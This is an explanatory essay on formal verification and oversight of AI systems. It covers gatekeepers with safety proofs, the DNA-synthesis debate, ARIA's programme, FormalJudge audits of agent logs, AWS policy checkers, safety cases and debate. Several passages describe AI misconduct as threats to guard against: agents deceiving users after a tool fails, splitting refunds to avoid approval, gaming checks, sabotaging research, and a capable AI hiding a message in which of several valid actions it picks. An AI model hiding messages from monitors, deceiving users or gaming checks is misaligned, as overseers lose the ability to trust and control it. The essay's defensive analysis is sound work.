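Suppose the cooling system takes one step a minute and *ε* is one in 100,000. Over a day, or 1,440 steps, the guaranteed probability is 98.6%. Over a year, it is about 0.5%, which is too low to be useful. The real probability may be far higher, because a wrong model often does no harm, but the proof doesn't establish that. Somebody also has to estimate *ε*, as with *d* in the bound *e* + *d*.

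One of their remedies is to approve a system for a short time only, and to shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Daily renewal alone would not improve the yearly figure, because 98.6% per day over 365 days multiplies to the same 0.5%. Renewal helps if somebody first checks the model against that day's measurements. A runtime monitor can do part of this checking continuously.

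Some people object that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. That seems right. They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to be a serious danger, then accurate enough models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every way of causing the harm.

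### Can a DNA machine be provably safe?

Much of the argument about the proposal has centred on DNA synthesis machines, which laboratories use to make DNA to order for research and medicine. Some experts fear that people could use these machines, with help from AI, to make a dangerous pathogen. In an earlier and bolder paper, *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that provable safety is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They wanted AI systems to supply safety proofs for the actions the systems recommend, and DNA synthesis machines were one of their examples. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explained that "provable" meant the laws of physics would make the harm impossible, not that a judge would be persuaded.

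"The machine is provably safe" could mean at least three things:

- It makes only sequences on an approved list.
- It never makes a sequence on a list of known dangers.
- It can make new sequences, and every one of them is harmless.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) mainly disputes the claim about new sequences. Proofs apply to systems with complete rules, and biology has no complete set of rules. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

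Even with perfect rules, a simulation needs to start from accurate data. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce more than a billion terabytes.

Dickson's other main objection is that anyone can check a proof about a design, but a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine matches that design. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a backdoor. Users of an online chatbot have no machine to inspect. Dickson expects that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to allow.

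Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool used by about a million developers, has a more general objection to the three-part design. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong, and says that proving DNA is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

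### Which objections survive

Omohundro replied in a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors. He writes that the 2023 paper never proposed a way to judge automatically which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the safe ones, and the proof would show that nobody, including an AI system, could make the machine produce any others.

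Dickson's points about biology don't affect this version. Let *L* be the approved list. The theorem is then:

For every sequence *s*, if the machine makes *s*, then *s* is in *L*.

Engineers could prove this about the control software without modelling the human body. But the board then has to make all the biological judgements when it decides on *L*. If it approves something harmful, the machine will make that product without violating the theorem.

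Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right that the problem has moved. Moving it still helps, because experts can study a sequence for months before approving it, and a proof can ensure that the machine follows their decision every time. But researchers often work with sequences that nobody has made before, and they would have to wait for the board to review them.

Dickson's criticism does address an example in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper: an AI that verifies whether a given sequence's "risk of harmful applications" stays below a set bound, using a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease. No such model exists. A comment on Dickson's post calls the criticism a straw man because the paper also mentions machines that cannot make certain pathogens. Dickson's objection defeats only the more ambitious proposal, which is to verify a sequence's risk.

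Ammann tries to rescue part of Dalrymple and colleagues' specification with an over-approximation. A virus that cannot enter human cells cannot infect anyone, so a gatekeeper could refuse everything that might enter them, without predicting the whole course of a disease. This would also block some useful gene therapies. The proposal answers the objection about data well, because setting a limit takes much less information than making a precise prediction. But it covers only infection, and the specification also includes toxic substances. It also requires reliable predictions about molecules, and Ammann says that the wider defence system built on this idea is too hard for current capabilities.

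Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware as a way to match a proof to a machine. A signature can show that nobody has altered the proof or the software, but not that the factory built the circuits according to the design. Ammann partly concedes this by noting that the hardware must be trustworthy too. Dickson's objection still holds in a weaker form, because even with a proof, inspectors would have to examine factories and machines, as they already do in other industries.

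Dickson also predicted that AI would not be a major help in verifying defences against serious threats until it was superintelligent, if ever. The proofs about the 123 libraries show that this was too pessimistic for software. The prediction could still be right for biology, because verification there is held back by a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of people to write proofs.

### What the proposal is for

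Ammann thinks the approach suits fields with solid science and no chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. It also doesn't suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation.

A capable AI might also hide a message in an action that passes every check. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, the AI can send 10 bits to somebody who knows the code by choosing one of them. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that no other solution meets the specification. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which limits the message to one bit. Few practical tasks have a single right answer, but engineers can often create one, for example by requiring the cheapest schedule and settling ties alphabetically.

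In a reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds accuses advocates of arguing for two different things, because they talk about closed, well-understood fields when discussing whether the idea is feasible and about powerful AI in general when explaining why it matters. Hatfield-Dodds calls the proposal "vaporware", software that developers announce but never deliver, and asks for a demonstration.

The charge of inconsistency has some merit. A proof that a grid controller is safe doesn't stop a chatbot from manipulating someone. Ammann anticipates this objection, arguing that many narrow applications could add up, and that secure power, water and computer systems would limit the damage any hostile AI could do. This is a reasonable case for protecting infrastructure, but it is a smaller claim than the claim to have the only path to controllable AGI.

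Runtime monitors are useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is right, and a monitor can detect when it stops being right. The vaccine store, for example, would still need a thermometer even if it had a perfect proof. Hatfield-Dodds's claim that advocates would have no use for monitors if they really had a guarantee is therefore a weaker point.

### Safe programs that no rulebook can clear

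In 2026 several papers raised a more abstract doubt, that some limits on a gatekeeper are mathematical and no progress in AI can remove them. The most detailed is *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), in which an AI submits programs and a gatekeeper must decide which may run. A program must never perform a certain action, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. The gatekeeper has a rulebook and accepts a program only with a *certificate*, a finite piece of evidence that a computer can check.

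Could a rulebook provide a certificate for every safe program and for no unsafe one? To see why not, take any computation *C* and write this program:

Run *C*. If it ever finishes, open the safe.

The program is safe exactly when *C* runs forever. If the perfect rulebook existed, we could find out whether *C* ever finishes by running *C* while searching for a certificate that the program is safe. Either *C* would finish or we would find a certificate, so we would always get an answer. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer this question for every computation, so the perfect rulebook cannot exist.

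Pérez-Acle also gives a recipe for a safe program that a particular rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified the program, the program would open the safe, and the certificate would be wrong. A rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program therefore never certifies this one, so the program searches forever and does nothing forbidden.

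A time limit makes the question answerable. If programs can run for at most an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one in isolation for an hour and watch what it does. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster on every program, because a program can run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts.

Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30% of the unsafe ones. A 64-step test missed only two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and a 128-step test missed none. These results are reassuring about accidents but much less so about a hostile AI, which would not write its programs at random.

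Omohundro's reply in the DNA debate applies here too. Engineers don't need to verify every possible program, because they can design systems that they can prove safe. If an AI must submit a proof with each program, the gatekeeper can reject any program without a valid one. This will exclude some safe programs, but it will admit no unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle agrees, and proves that a gatekeeper can work if some checkable list includes everything it must admit and nothing forbidden. Linux already works this way for small programs that extend its kernel, running only those it can prove safe.

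The theorem therefore rules out a gatekeeper that is both perfectly safe and perfectly permissive. It does not establish how much useful work a strict gatekeeper would block, so engineers will have to find that out in each field.

Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to require something a program visibly does. "The program obtains a signed approval before its first payment" is easier to certify than "the program never makes an improper payment", since a short record of the run can be enough to verify it. The easier rule is also weaker, because whoever signs the approval has to judge whether the payment is proper.

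In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims a stronger limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan proves that above some level of complexity, no sound verifier can prove the combined statement "this case complies with the policy and its complexity is above *n*". Hasan concludes from this that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above that level.

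The conclusion doesn't follow, because the verifier is only unable to prove the part about complexity, and nobody needs that part. Suppose the policy is a speed limit of 30 km/h and each case records a car's speed along with a huge, irregular image of the street. The image can make the case as complex as we like, but a verifier can still read the speed and compare it with 30.

Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, reach a result closer to Pérez-Acle's. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is accurate, and it has human-level reasoning if it always matches or exceeds human ability. Under strict versions of these definitions, no system can have all three properties, so an accurate and trusted gatekeeper must sometimes fail to settle a case that a person could.

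### ARIA changes course

During this debate, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was funding an attempt to put Guaranteed Safe AI into practice. Its Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan had three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. Researchers were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

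In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand, which would have paid a specialist team to develop AI that could use the programme's tools. Applications for the next phase were about to close. Dalrymple explains the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and ordinary commercial models seemed likely to acquire most of the necessary skills soon. Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would probably select no team, and the agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just cancel the strand.

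By May 2026, Ammann had become programme director and set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis. Ammann gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had progressed faster than expected, so £18 million meant for machine learning would go into the mathematical tools. The second is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. The November interview had included only the first reason.

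The first reason has held up well so far, since commercial models wrote the library proofs a few months later. The second gives up more of the original plan. A gatekeeper protects the public from a powerful AI only if the AI's developer agrees to use one. Making a water system more secure protects people from any AI without that agreement, but only against attacks on that system.

The programme now puts cybersecurity first. In the interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified *firewall*, a program that controls which data may pass between networks. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals along their own wires, but many now send them over the internet, where attackers can reach them. DARPA's HACMS programme showed that verified software could withstand skilled attackers, and AI might make such software cheap to produce. Software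 projects also produce results faster than physical ones, which matters to people who expect AI to change society soon.

### People who audit specifications

Under the new plan, large numbers of AI agents would write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will increasingly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. One part of the programme therefore concerns how people can check these. Tools would show them unusual cases, examples that a specification wrongly allows, and unstated assumptions. If this works, a few people could direct many more agents and check their output.

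For the vaccine store, such a tool might show that the specification allows the temperature to fall to −20 °C, which would ruin many vaccines. Most people would see the problem at once when given this case, though they might never have thought of it themselves.

The same help could make auditors careless. Like the British mammogram readers, they may assume nothing is wrong when the AI flags nothing. Two precautions are to have auditors write down their own concerns before they see the AI's output, and to plant known faults in some specifications to measure how many the auditors find.

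Ammann also asks who should choose the level of risk. Whoever writes a specification that allows a blackout once in ten years is choosing for everyone connected to the grid. The programme is looking for ways to let the people affected deliberate on such choices, and for mathematical rules to combine their preferences. Another of ARIA's open problems is Dickson's objection about how an outsider can know that a proof belongs to the system in front of them and not to some other system.

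### From correctness to consistency

Ammann suggests that verification of scientific models, such as those of the climate, epidemics or the economy, may need to shift its aim "from correctness to consistency". In these fields the evidence comes from many sources, and scientists often don't know what causes what. Proving a forecast correct would require a trustworthy model of the world, which scientists are still trying to develop. Software can still check that a model's parts agree with one another and that its conclusions follow from its stated assumptions.

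Suppose that in one team's epidemic model, each infected person would infect 3 others if nobody were immune. If 40% of people are immune, the number falls to 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Another team, planning hospital beds, has used 1.2 for the same population. A consistency check would find the contradiction. After ten rounds of infection, 100 cases would lead to about 36,000 new cases a round at 1.8 but only about 620 at 1.2.

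If both teams use 1.8, the check passes. But if the true starting figure were 5 instead of 3, each person would infect 3 others even with 40% immune, and both teams would be badly wrong in the same way. To discover this, people have to collect data on real infections and judge how good the data are.

### Energy grids and clinical trials

Ammann names balancing energy grids and designing clinical trials as areas where verified AI could eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Neither of ARIA's two stated reasons for turning to cybersecurity was that a project on grids or trials had failed, so those reasons don't support reading the move as an admission that proofs cannot work in these areas. The programme hasn't shown that proofs can work there either. In May 2026 both areas were only on a list of possible applications, and some of the money for applications was still unallocated.

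The physics of a grid is well understood, and engineers already know what kind of proof they would want. Let *x* be the difference between the grid's frequency and its target. Suppose a controller reduces *x* by at least a fifth every second, and let *V* = *x*². Each second, *V* falls to at most 0.8² = 0.64 of its previous value. The frequency therefore returns towards its target, and a grid that starts within a permitted range never leaves it. *V* is an example of a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that must keep falling until the system is back at its target.

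For a large grid run by a neural network, nobody could find a suitable *V* by hand. The programme proposes to train a second network to supply one and have a small, trusted program check that *V* always falls. Similar problems in this year's contest for network verification tools described a situation with two to six numbers, while a national grid has thousands of generators and lines. The world model would also have to include storms, broken equipment and sudden changes in demand.

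Clinical trials are further from this kind of proof. Ammann lists them with the scientific models, for which software may be able to check only consistency. A proof could show that a trial's design gives a useless drug at most a 5% chance of appearing to work, provided that staff assign patients at random and few patients drop out. It could not show beforehand that the drug is safe, because that is one of the things the trial is meant to find out. Doctors and regulators would still have to choose what to measure and how much risk is acceptable, as the Swedish researchers did when they set a margin of 20% for interval cancers.

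Ammann writes that it is hard to forecast how far these methods will spread, and leaves open whether ARIA should invite another round of applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

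## Checking an AI agent's actions against written rules

Power grids and clinical trials are hard to verify partly because somebody first has to model storms or patients. An online shop that lets an AI agent handle refunds has an easier task. An *agent* is a language model that acts through software tools, for instance by looking up orders and making payments, and the software can log everything it does. The shop's rules already exist too, though in plain English. Suppose one of them is:

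*Refunds over 500 pounds need a manager's approval; none after 30 days unless the item is faulty.*

The log shows the amount, the dates and whether a manager approved, but someone has to judge whether the item is faulty. The usual way to oversee agents is to have a second language model assess the whole log. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *FormalJudge* that this second model is unreliable in the same ways as the agent, and that a deceptive agent can mislead it. Their system, of the same name, uses a language model only to answer small questions and uses formal logic for the reasoning.

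### From a request to a verdict

FormalJudge works in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the user's request into small factual questions about what the agent did.
2. Ordinary software reads prices, dates and other structured data straight from the log. A language model answers the remaining questions, seeing only the relevant part of the log each time.
3. A language model writes the requirements as formulas about those answers, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.
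4. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, works out whether all the requirements hold.

For example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800 and says that if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The $750 total satisfies the budget formula, but the hotel starts a day too early, so the date formula fails and the verdict is "unsafe". A model that reads the whole log at once might miss the one-day difference.

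This example also contains a specification gap. The paper's formula requires only that the hotel booking starts on the arrival day *or later*. A booking from 20 March would pass, even though the traveller would have no hotel for the first four nights.

In another example, an agent has to read a PDF about media ethics and summarise its three most contentious dilemmas. The tool for opening the file fails, and the agent writes a fluent memo anyway. FormalJudge has 15 yes-or-no questions for deception cases, and three of them settle this one: whether a tool failed, whether the agent gave a substantive answer, and whether it told the user about the problem. The answers are yes, yes and no, which count as deception under FormalJudge's rules. A language model that gave a single overall verdict classified the agent as honest.

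### How well FormalJudge did

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on seven agents and three sets of tasks. Agent-SafetyBench tests whether agents avoid harmful actions, such as clicking on a link in a scam email. VitaBench consists of errands with many constraints, such as ordering food and booking travel. Deceivers has tasks like the one with the PDF. The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven agents. Claude Opus 4.5 was the judging model throughout.

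| Tasks | Single opinion | Model writes a checking program in Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| VitaBench | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Deceivers | 65% | 75% | 94% |

The average gain over a single opinion is about 18 percentage points in these results, though the paper's summary gives 16.6%. Having the model write a program helped more than asking it to reason step by step, showing it examples or tidying up the log.

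The answers treated as correct came largely from AI models rather than people. For VitaBench, the paper's appendix names Claude Opus 4.5 as their source, so FormalJudge's 75% there partly measures the model's consistency with itself. The appendix also lists a language model that combines the VitaBench results, so the last step may not have been pure logic.

On Deceivers, the researchers knew which tools they had broken. They expected an agent to count as deceptive if its tools were broken and it gave a substantive answer without admitting the problem. FormalJudge applies almost exactly the same rule, so the 94% is good evidence that a language model can answer the small questions, but weak evidence that the rule captures deception in general.

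It's also unclear how much the formal step contributes. Once the facts are fixed, a few lines of Python can check that 750 is at most 800 and get the same answer as Z3. Most of the improvement may come from asking small questions. The paper describes a method that first extracts facts and then has a language model reason about them. Testing it would help separate the two effects, but the main results don't include it.

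Checks backed by proof have also done well on computer programs. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), a language model judged whether each of 206 programs was correct. Half of them were, but the model rejected 56 of those 103, and it was wrong about 58 programs in total. A method that gave a verdict only when it had a proof reached 92% precision, compared with 72% for the model's judgements.

Zhou and colleagues also found that a 7-billion-parameter model using FormalJudge detected deception by agents ten times its size with over 90% accuracy. This is encouraging for overseeing systems more capable than the overseer. In another test, agents saw which formula they had broken and tried again. Over three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8%, while a small model's rose only from 30.8% to 49.4%. But an agent that sees the formulas may learn to satisfy them without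 serving their purpose, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that someone could design an agent to meet a specification while pursuing a hidden aim.

They trace most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes derives the wrong requirements from the request or misreads the log, and Z3 can't correct either mistake.

### The refund rule as a formula

Let *a* be the amount in pounds and *t* the number of days since the purchase. Let *m* mean that a manager approved the refund, and *f* that the item is faulty. The shop's rule allows a refund if

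(*a* ≤ 500 or *m*) and (*t* ≤ 30 or *f*).

| Amount | Manager approved | Days since purchase | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| £620 | Yes | 12 | Allowed, faulty or not |
| £620 | No | 45 | Refused, faulty or not |
| £80 | No | 45 | Allowed only if faulty |

The log alone is enough to settle the first two claims, but the third depends entirely on *f*. If whoever judges the item is right 90% of the time, so are the verdicts on such claims, however good the logic is. If 100 of the shop's 1,000 claims are of this kind, about 10 verdicts will be wrong, and rechecking the formula won't reveal them.

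"Faulty" is open-textured, like "vehicle" in the rule about the park. A kettle that boils but whistles oddly could count either way. The shop could have a technician decide and record the decision in the log, as a manager does with approvals.

The rule also doesn't specify whether the 30 days run from purchase or delivery, and the formula above assumes purchase. An agent could also split a £900 refund into two payments of £450, neither of which would need approval. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which presents another system of this kind, warns that if the written policy omits a condition, enforcing the policy cannot supply it.

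Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a tool that checks such rules before an agent acts, much like the gatekeeper in Guaranteed Safe AI. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the tool intercepts each request the agent makes to other software and either allows or denies it. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a later addition that covers the order of actions and their cumulative effect. With it, the shop could require approval before payment and count split refunds together.

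### How small errors add up

Many rules need more than one judged fact. Suppose a verdict depends on ten answers, each right 98% of the time, and that the errors are independent. The probability that all ten are right is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

So at least one answer will be wrong in about 18% of cases. With 15 answers, the chance that all are right falls to 74%. For all ten to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

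The errors may not be independent, since the same model answers all the questions and may misread the same confusing log each time. All ten answers would be right 98% of the time if the errors always occurred together and 80% of the time if they never overlapped, so assuming independence gives a figure close to the worst case.

When an action must meet every requirement on a long list, wrong answers cause many wrong rejections but few wrong approvals. Suppose there are ten requirements, each depending on one answer that has a 2% chance of being wrong. The system will wrongly reject an action that meets all ten 18% of the time. It will approve an action that breaks exactly one only if it gets that answer wrong and the other nine right, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.98⁹, or about 1.7%.

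Exceptions have the opposite effect, because each "unless" is another way to obtain approval. If a rule has five exceptions and none applies, there is still a 9.6% chance that the system will find at least one that seems to. An agent or a customer who wants the refund can also try each exception in turn.

### What Amazon's 99% measures

AWS also sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that tests what a chatbot tells people rather than what an agent does. AWS's launch announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), does not define the percentage in its title.

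A company uploads a policy document, and language models turn it into variables and logical rules. One rule might be that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service can take parental leave. Suppose someone who has worked full-time for 18 months asks whether they can take parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. Several language models independently translate the question and answer into logic. If enough of them agree, a solver checks the translation against the rules. In this case, it finds the answer valid. The solver can also find that an answer is invalid or that it depends on facts nobody has mentioned. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that the solver's step is mathematically sound but that the translation may contain errors.

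The company's own staff are responsible for reviewing the rules. AWS gives them a report that links each rule to the sentences it came from and gives scores for how well the rules cover and match the document. The report is meant for people who know the subject but can't read formal logic. Staff can also write test questions, or look at situations the software generates from the rules and decide whether each could really happen.

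An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, report how the service performed on questions about 59 documents. They target *soundness*, which they define as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, so a checker that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. The service wrongly approved an answer in 10 of 1,689 decisions, which gave it a soundness of 99.4%. But it approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers (14.9%), and 42.4% of all its decisions were right.

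Of the 179 answers the service approved, 10 (5.6%) were wrong. This percentage is the more useful figure for a customer who has just received an approved answer. When approval required three language models to agree, they approved 30 wrong answers, but also 366 correct ones.

An and colleagues defend the trade-off. They argue that in a bank or an airline, telling a customer something false does more harm than passing a good answer to staff, and the company can also have the chatbot revise a rejected answer. This is reasonable if the company has enough staff. But AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs", and a buyer would be unlikely to guess from this that the service might miss 85% of correct responses. The figure may come from a different test, but AWS doesn't explain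 it there either.

Nobody had reviewed the rules in that test. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the rules. The checker then approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong answers, down from 2. The improvement is plausible, but a checker that approved 15% of wrong answers would still have about a 5% chance of approving none of the 18. The reviewers had also used some of the test questions while correcting the rules.

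The reviewers found questions that no solver could have settled. For example, passengers may get a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours, but the policy doesn't make clear whether those who took the delayed flight can claim, so somebody at the airline has to decide.

Even with good rules, a "valid" result covers only what the variables can express. In an AWS example, a student claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the rules have a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the service may find the claim valid. It should list "fake doctor's note" as something it couldn't translate, but it only reports its findings, so the company has to check that list and decide what to do.

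### Measuring whether a rule fits its author's intention

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the general problem *intent formalisation*, which means translating what somebody wants into specifications a computer can check. A request can be ambiguous even when it looks precise. If a user asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, they might want to keep one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or remove every number that repeats (1, 3, 4), and only they know which.

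Lahiri's method measures a specification against cases the user has already decided. A specification is *sound* if it accepts every correct result. (This is nearly the opposite of An and colleagues' soundness, which means not accepting wrong results.) It is *complete* to the extent that it rejects results altered to make them wrong.

Suppose the shop's owner has decided four claims, two of them refunds and two refusals, and the formal rule is "pay a refund *only if* the conditions hold". All four decisions satisfy the rule, so it is sound on these cases. If the agent made the opposite decision on each claim, the rule would catch the two wrong refunds but miss the two wrong refusals, because it never requires the agent to pay anyone. Its completeness is therefore 50%. Changing "only if" to "if and only if" raises this to 100%.

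The same slip occurred in a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. Across the evaluation, the automated measures exposed three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

Lahiri also reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects, including some that an older tool had missed. Another system, TiCoder, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs that give different results, and has the user choose the right one. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%. For the refund rule, a good question would be whether a faulty £620 oven returned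 after 45 days still needs a manager's approval. ARIA's planned tools for auditing specifications would also show people unusual cases.

Plain-language explanations can also help. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) gave people precise summaries of which requests a cloud-computing access policy allows. Accuracy rose from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task, reviewing a change to a policy.

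These measures depend on the cases people think of. If none of the shop's four claims involves a split refund, completeness can be 100% without any test of split refunds. Most results in Lahiri's survey also come from small, self-contained programs, and Lahiri lists larger systems as an open problem.

When there are no decided cases to check against, researchers can compare independent translations of the same text. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had two language models separately formalise the numerical entry criteria for 96 clinical trials. When the same model did both translations, they agreed in 59.3% of the trials that could be compared. The strongest pair of models agreed in 34.4% and contradicted each other in 42.7%. The instructions probably caused some of this disagreement, because one model had to keep to the exact wording while the other had to infer what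 the doctors meant. In an earlier version of the experiment, both models started from the same list of extracted facts, so they could hardly disagree. The fact that 50 of 52 checks succeeded at the first attempt was therefore no evidence that the extracted facts were right.

Taking a majority vote among translations is risky too. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) studied 20 security requirements at AWS, with experts deciding which translations were safe to enforce. In 25% of cases, the majority's choice would have allowed something the requirement forbids. Their method orders the candidate rules from strict to lax and moves to a laxer one only if a language model accepts that whatever else it allows still meets the requirement. This method made no unsafe choices in the 20 cases, but made at least 3 in another 152.

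If the language model wrongly refuses a step, the resulting rule is stricter than necessary. For example, the shop's refund rule might omit the exception for faulty items. It would then never allow a refund that the shop's policy forbids, but it would deny one to every customer whose kettle failed on day 31.

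## A safety case that joins a theorem to human judgement

The shop can check most refunds with a formula and ask a technician about the rest. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for an AI system that does scientific research. Its developer could instead write a safety case that combines proofs, test results and expert opinions.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence that supports them, and arguments that explain why the evidence is enough. Large claims rest on smaller ones. For an insulin pump, the main claim might be that adults can safely use it at home, and three smaller claims could support it:

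- The program never orders more than ten units in any 60 minutes. The evidence is a machine-checked proof.
- The motor delivers what the program orders. The evidence is a series of bench tests.
- Ten units an hour is safe for these patients. The evidence is the opinion of diabetes doctors.

The argument has to show that these claims are enough. A reviewer could object that they aren't, because none of them rules out a pump that delivers too little.

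Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power have long worked this way, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They design a system to a precise specification and search systematically for hazards, for example by working backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. They then break a claim such as "the aircraft control system is acceptably safe" into claims about components, processes and operating conditions. The evidence for these claims includes design checks, test results and formal proofs. After the engineers validate the system, the case changes little unless they change the design.

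AI systems don't fit this pattern well. Developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. Often they have no correct answers to test it against, so they compare it with the people or software it would replace. When a company builds on another firm's model, that model may also change without notice. Lee and colleagues therefore sort the evidence for AI safety cases into seven families: formal methods, tests, comparisons, expert opinion, data from use, studies of a model's inner workings, and modelling.

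### A research assistant in a sealed datacentre

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to build such a case around a theorem. Its four authors all worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They call it a sketch because the system is hypothetical and much of the evidence does not exist yet.

The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and is somewhat better at it than people. The worry is that it might sabotage the work, for instance by faking results. The company keeps it in a datacentre with no outside connection, sends it a question, and lets it run for perhaps 12 hours, in which it does one or two weeks of human work. The agent sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre.

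Developers normally train an AI system by rewarding good answers, but here they may not be able to tell which answers are good. Buhl and three colleagues propose to solve this with debate, a method that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, suggested in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei.

### How debate works

Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

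The debaters save the judge's time by narrowing the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. A second AI reviews the change and claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes a single step, a call to a library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up a version number, without reading the rest of the code.

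This works only if the reviewer is good at finding faults. If the reviewer missed a worse fault in the same change, the judge would never learn of it.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove how little human judging such a debate can need. They treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a procedure that takes a question and returns an answer, and whose inner workings the mathematics ignores. Suppose that an AI reaches its answer in *T* steps, some of which depend on human judgement. In the simplest version of the debate:

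1. Debater A writes out all *T* steps.
2. Debater B accepts the answer or points to one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

If A's reasoning is correct, any step B picks will pass, and if it is wrong, B can find a faulty step by redoing the work. The honest debater needs only slightly more computing than solving the problem takes, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however large *T* is.

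People don't always agree, so another theorem lets the oracle answer "yes" with some probability. Suppose an AI is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If its opponent objects, people look at the study, and the AI wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

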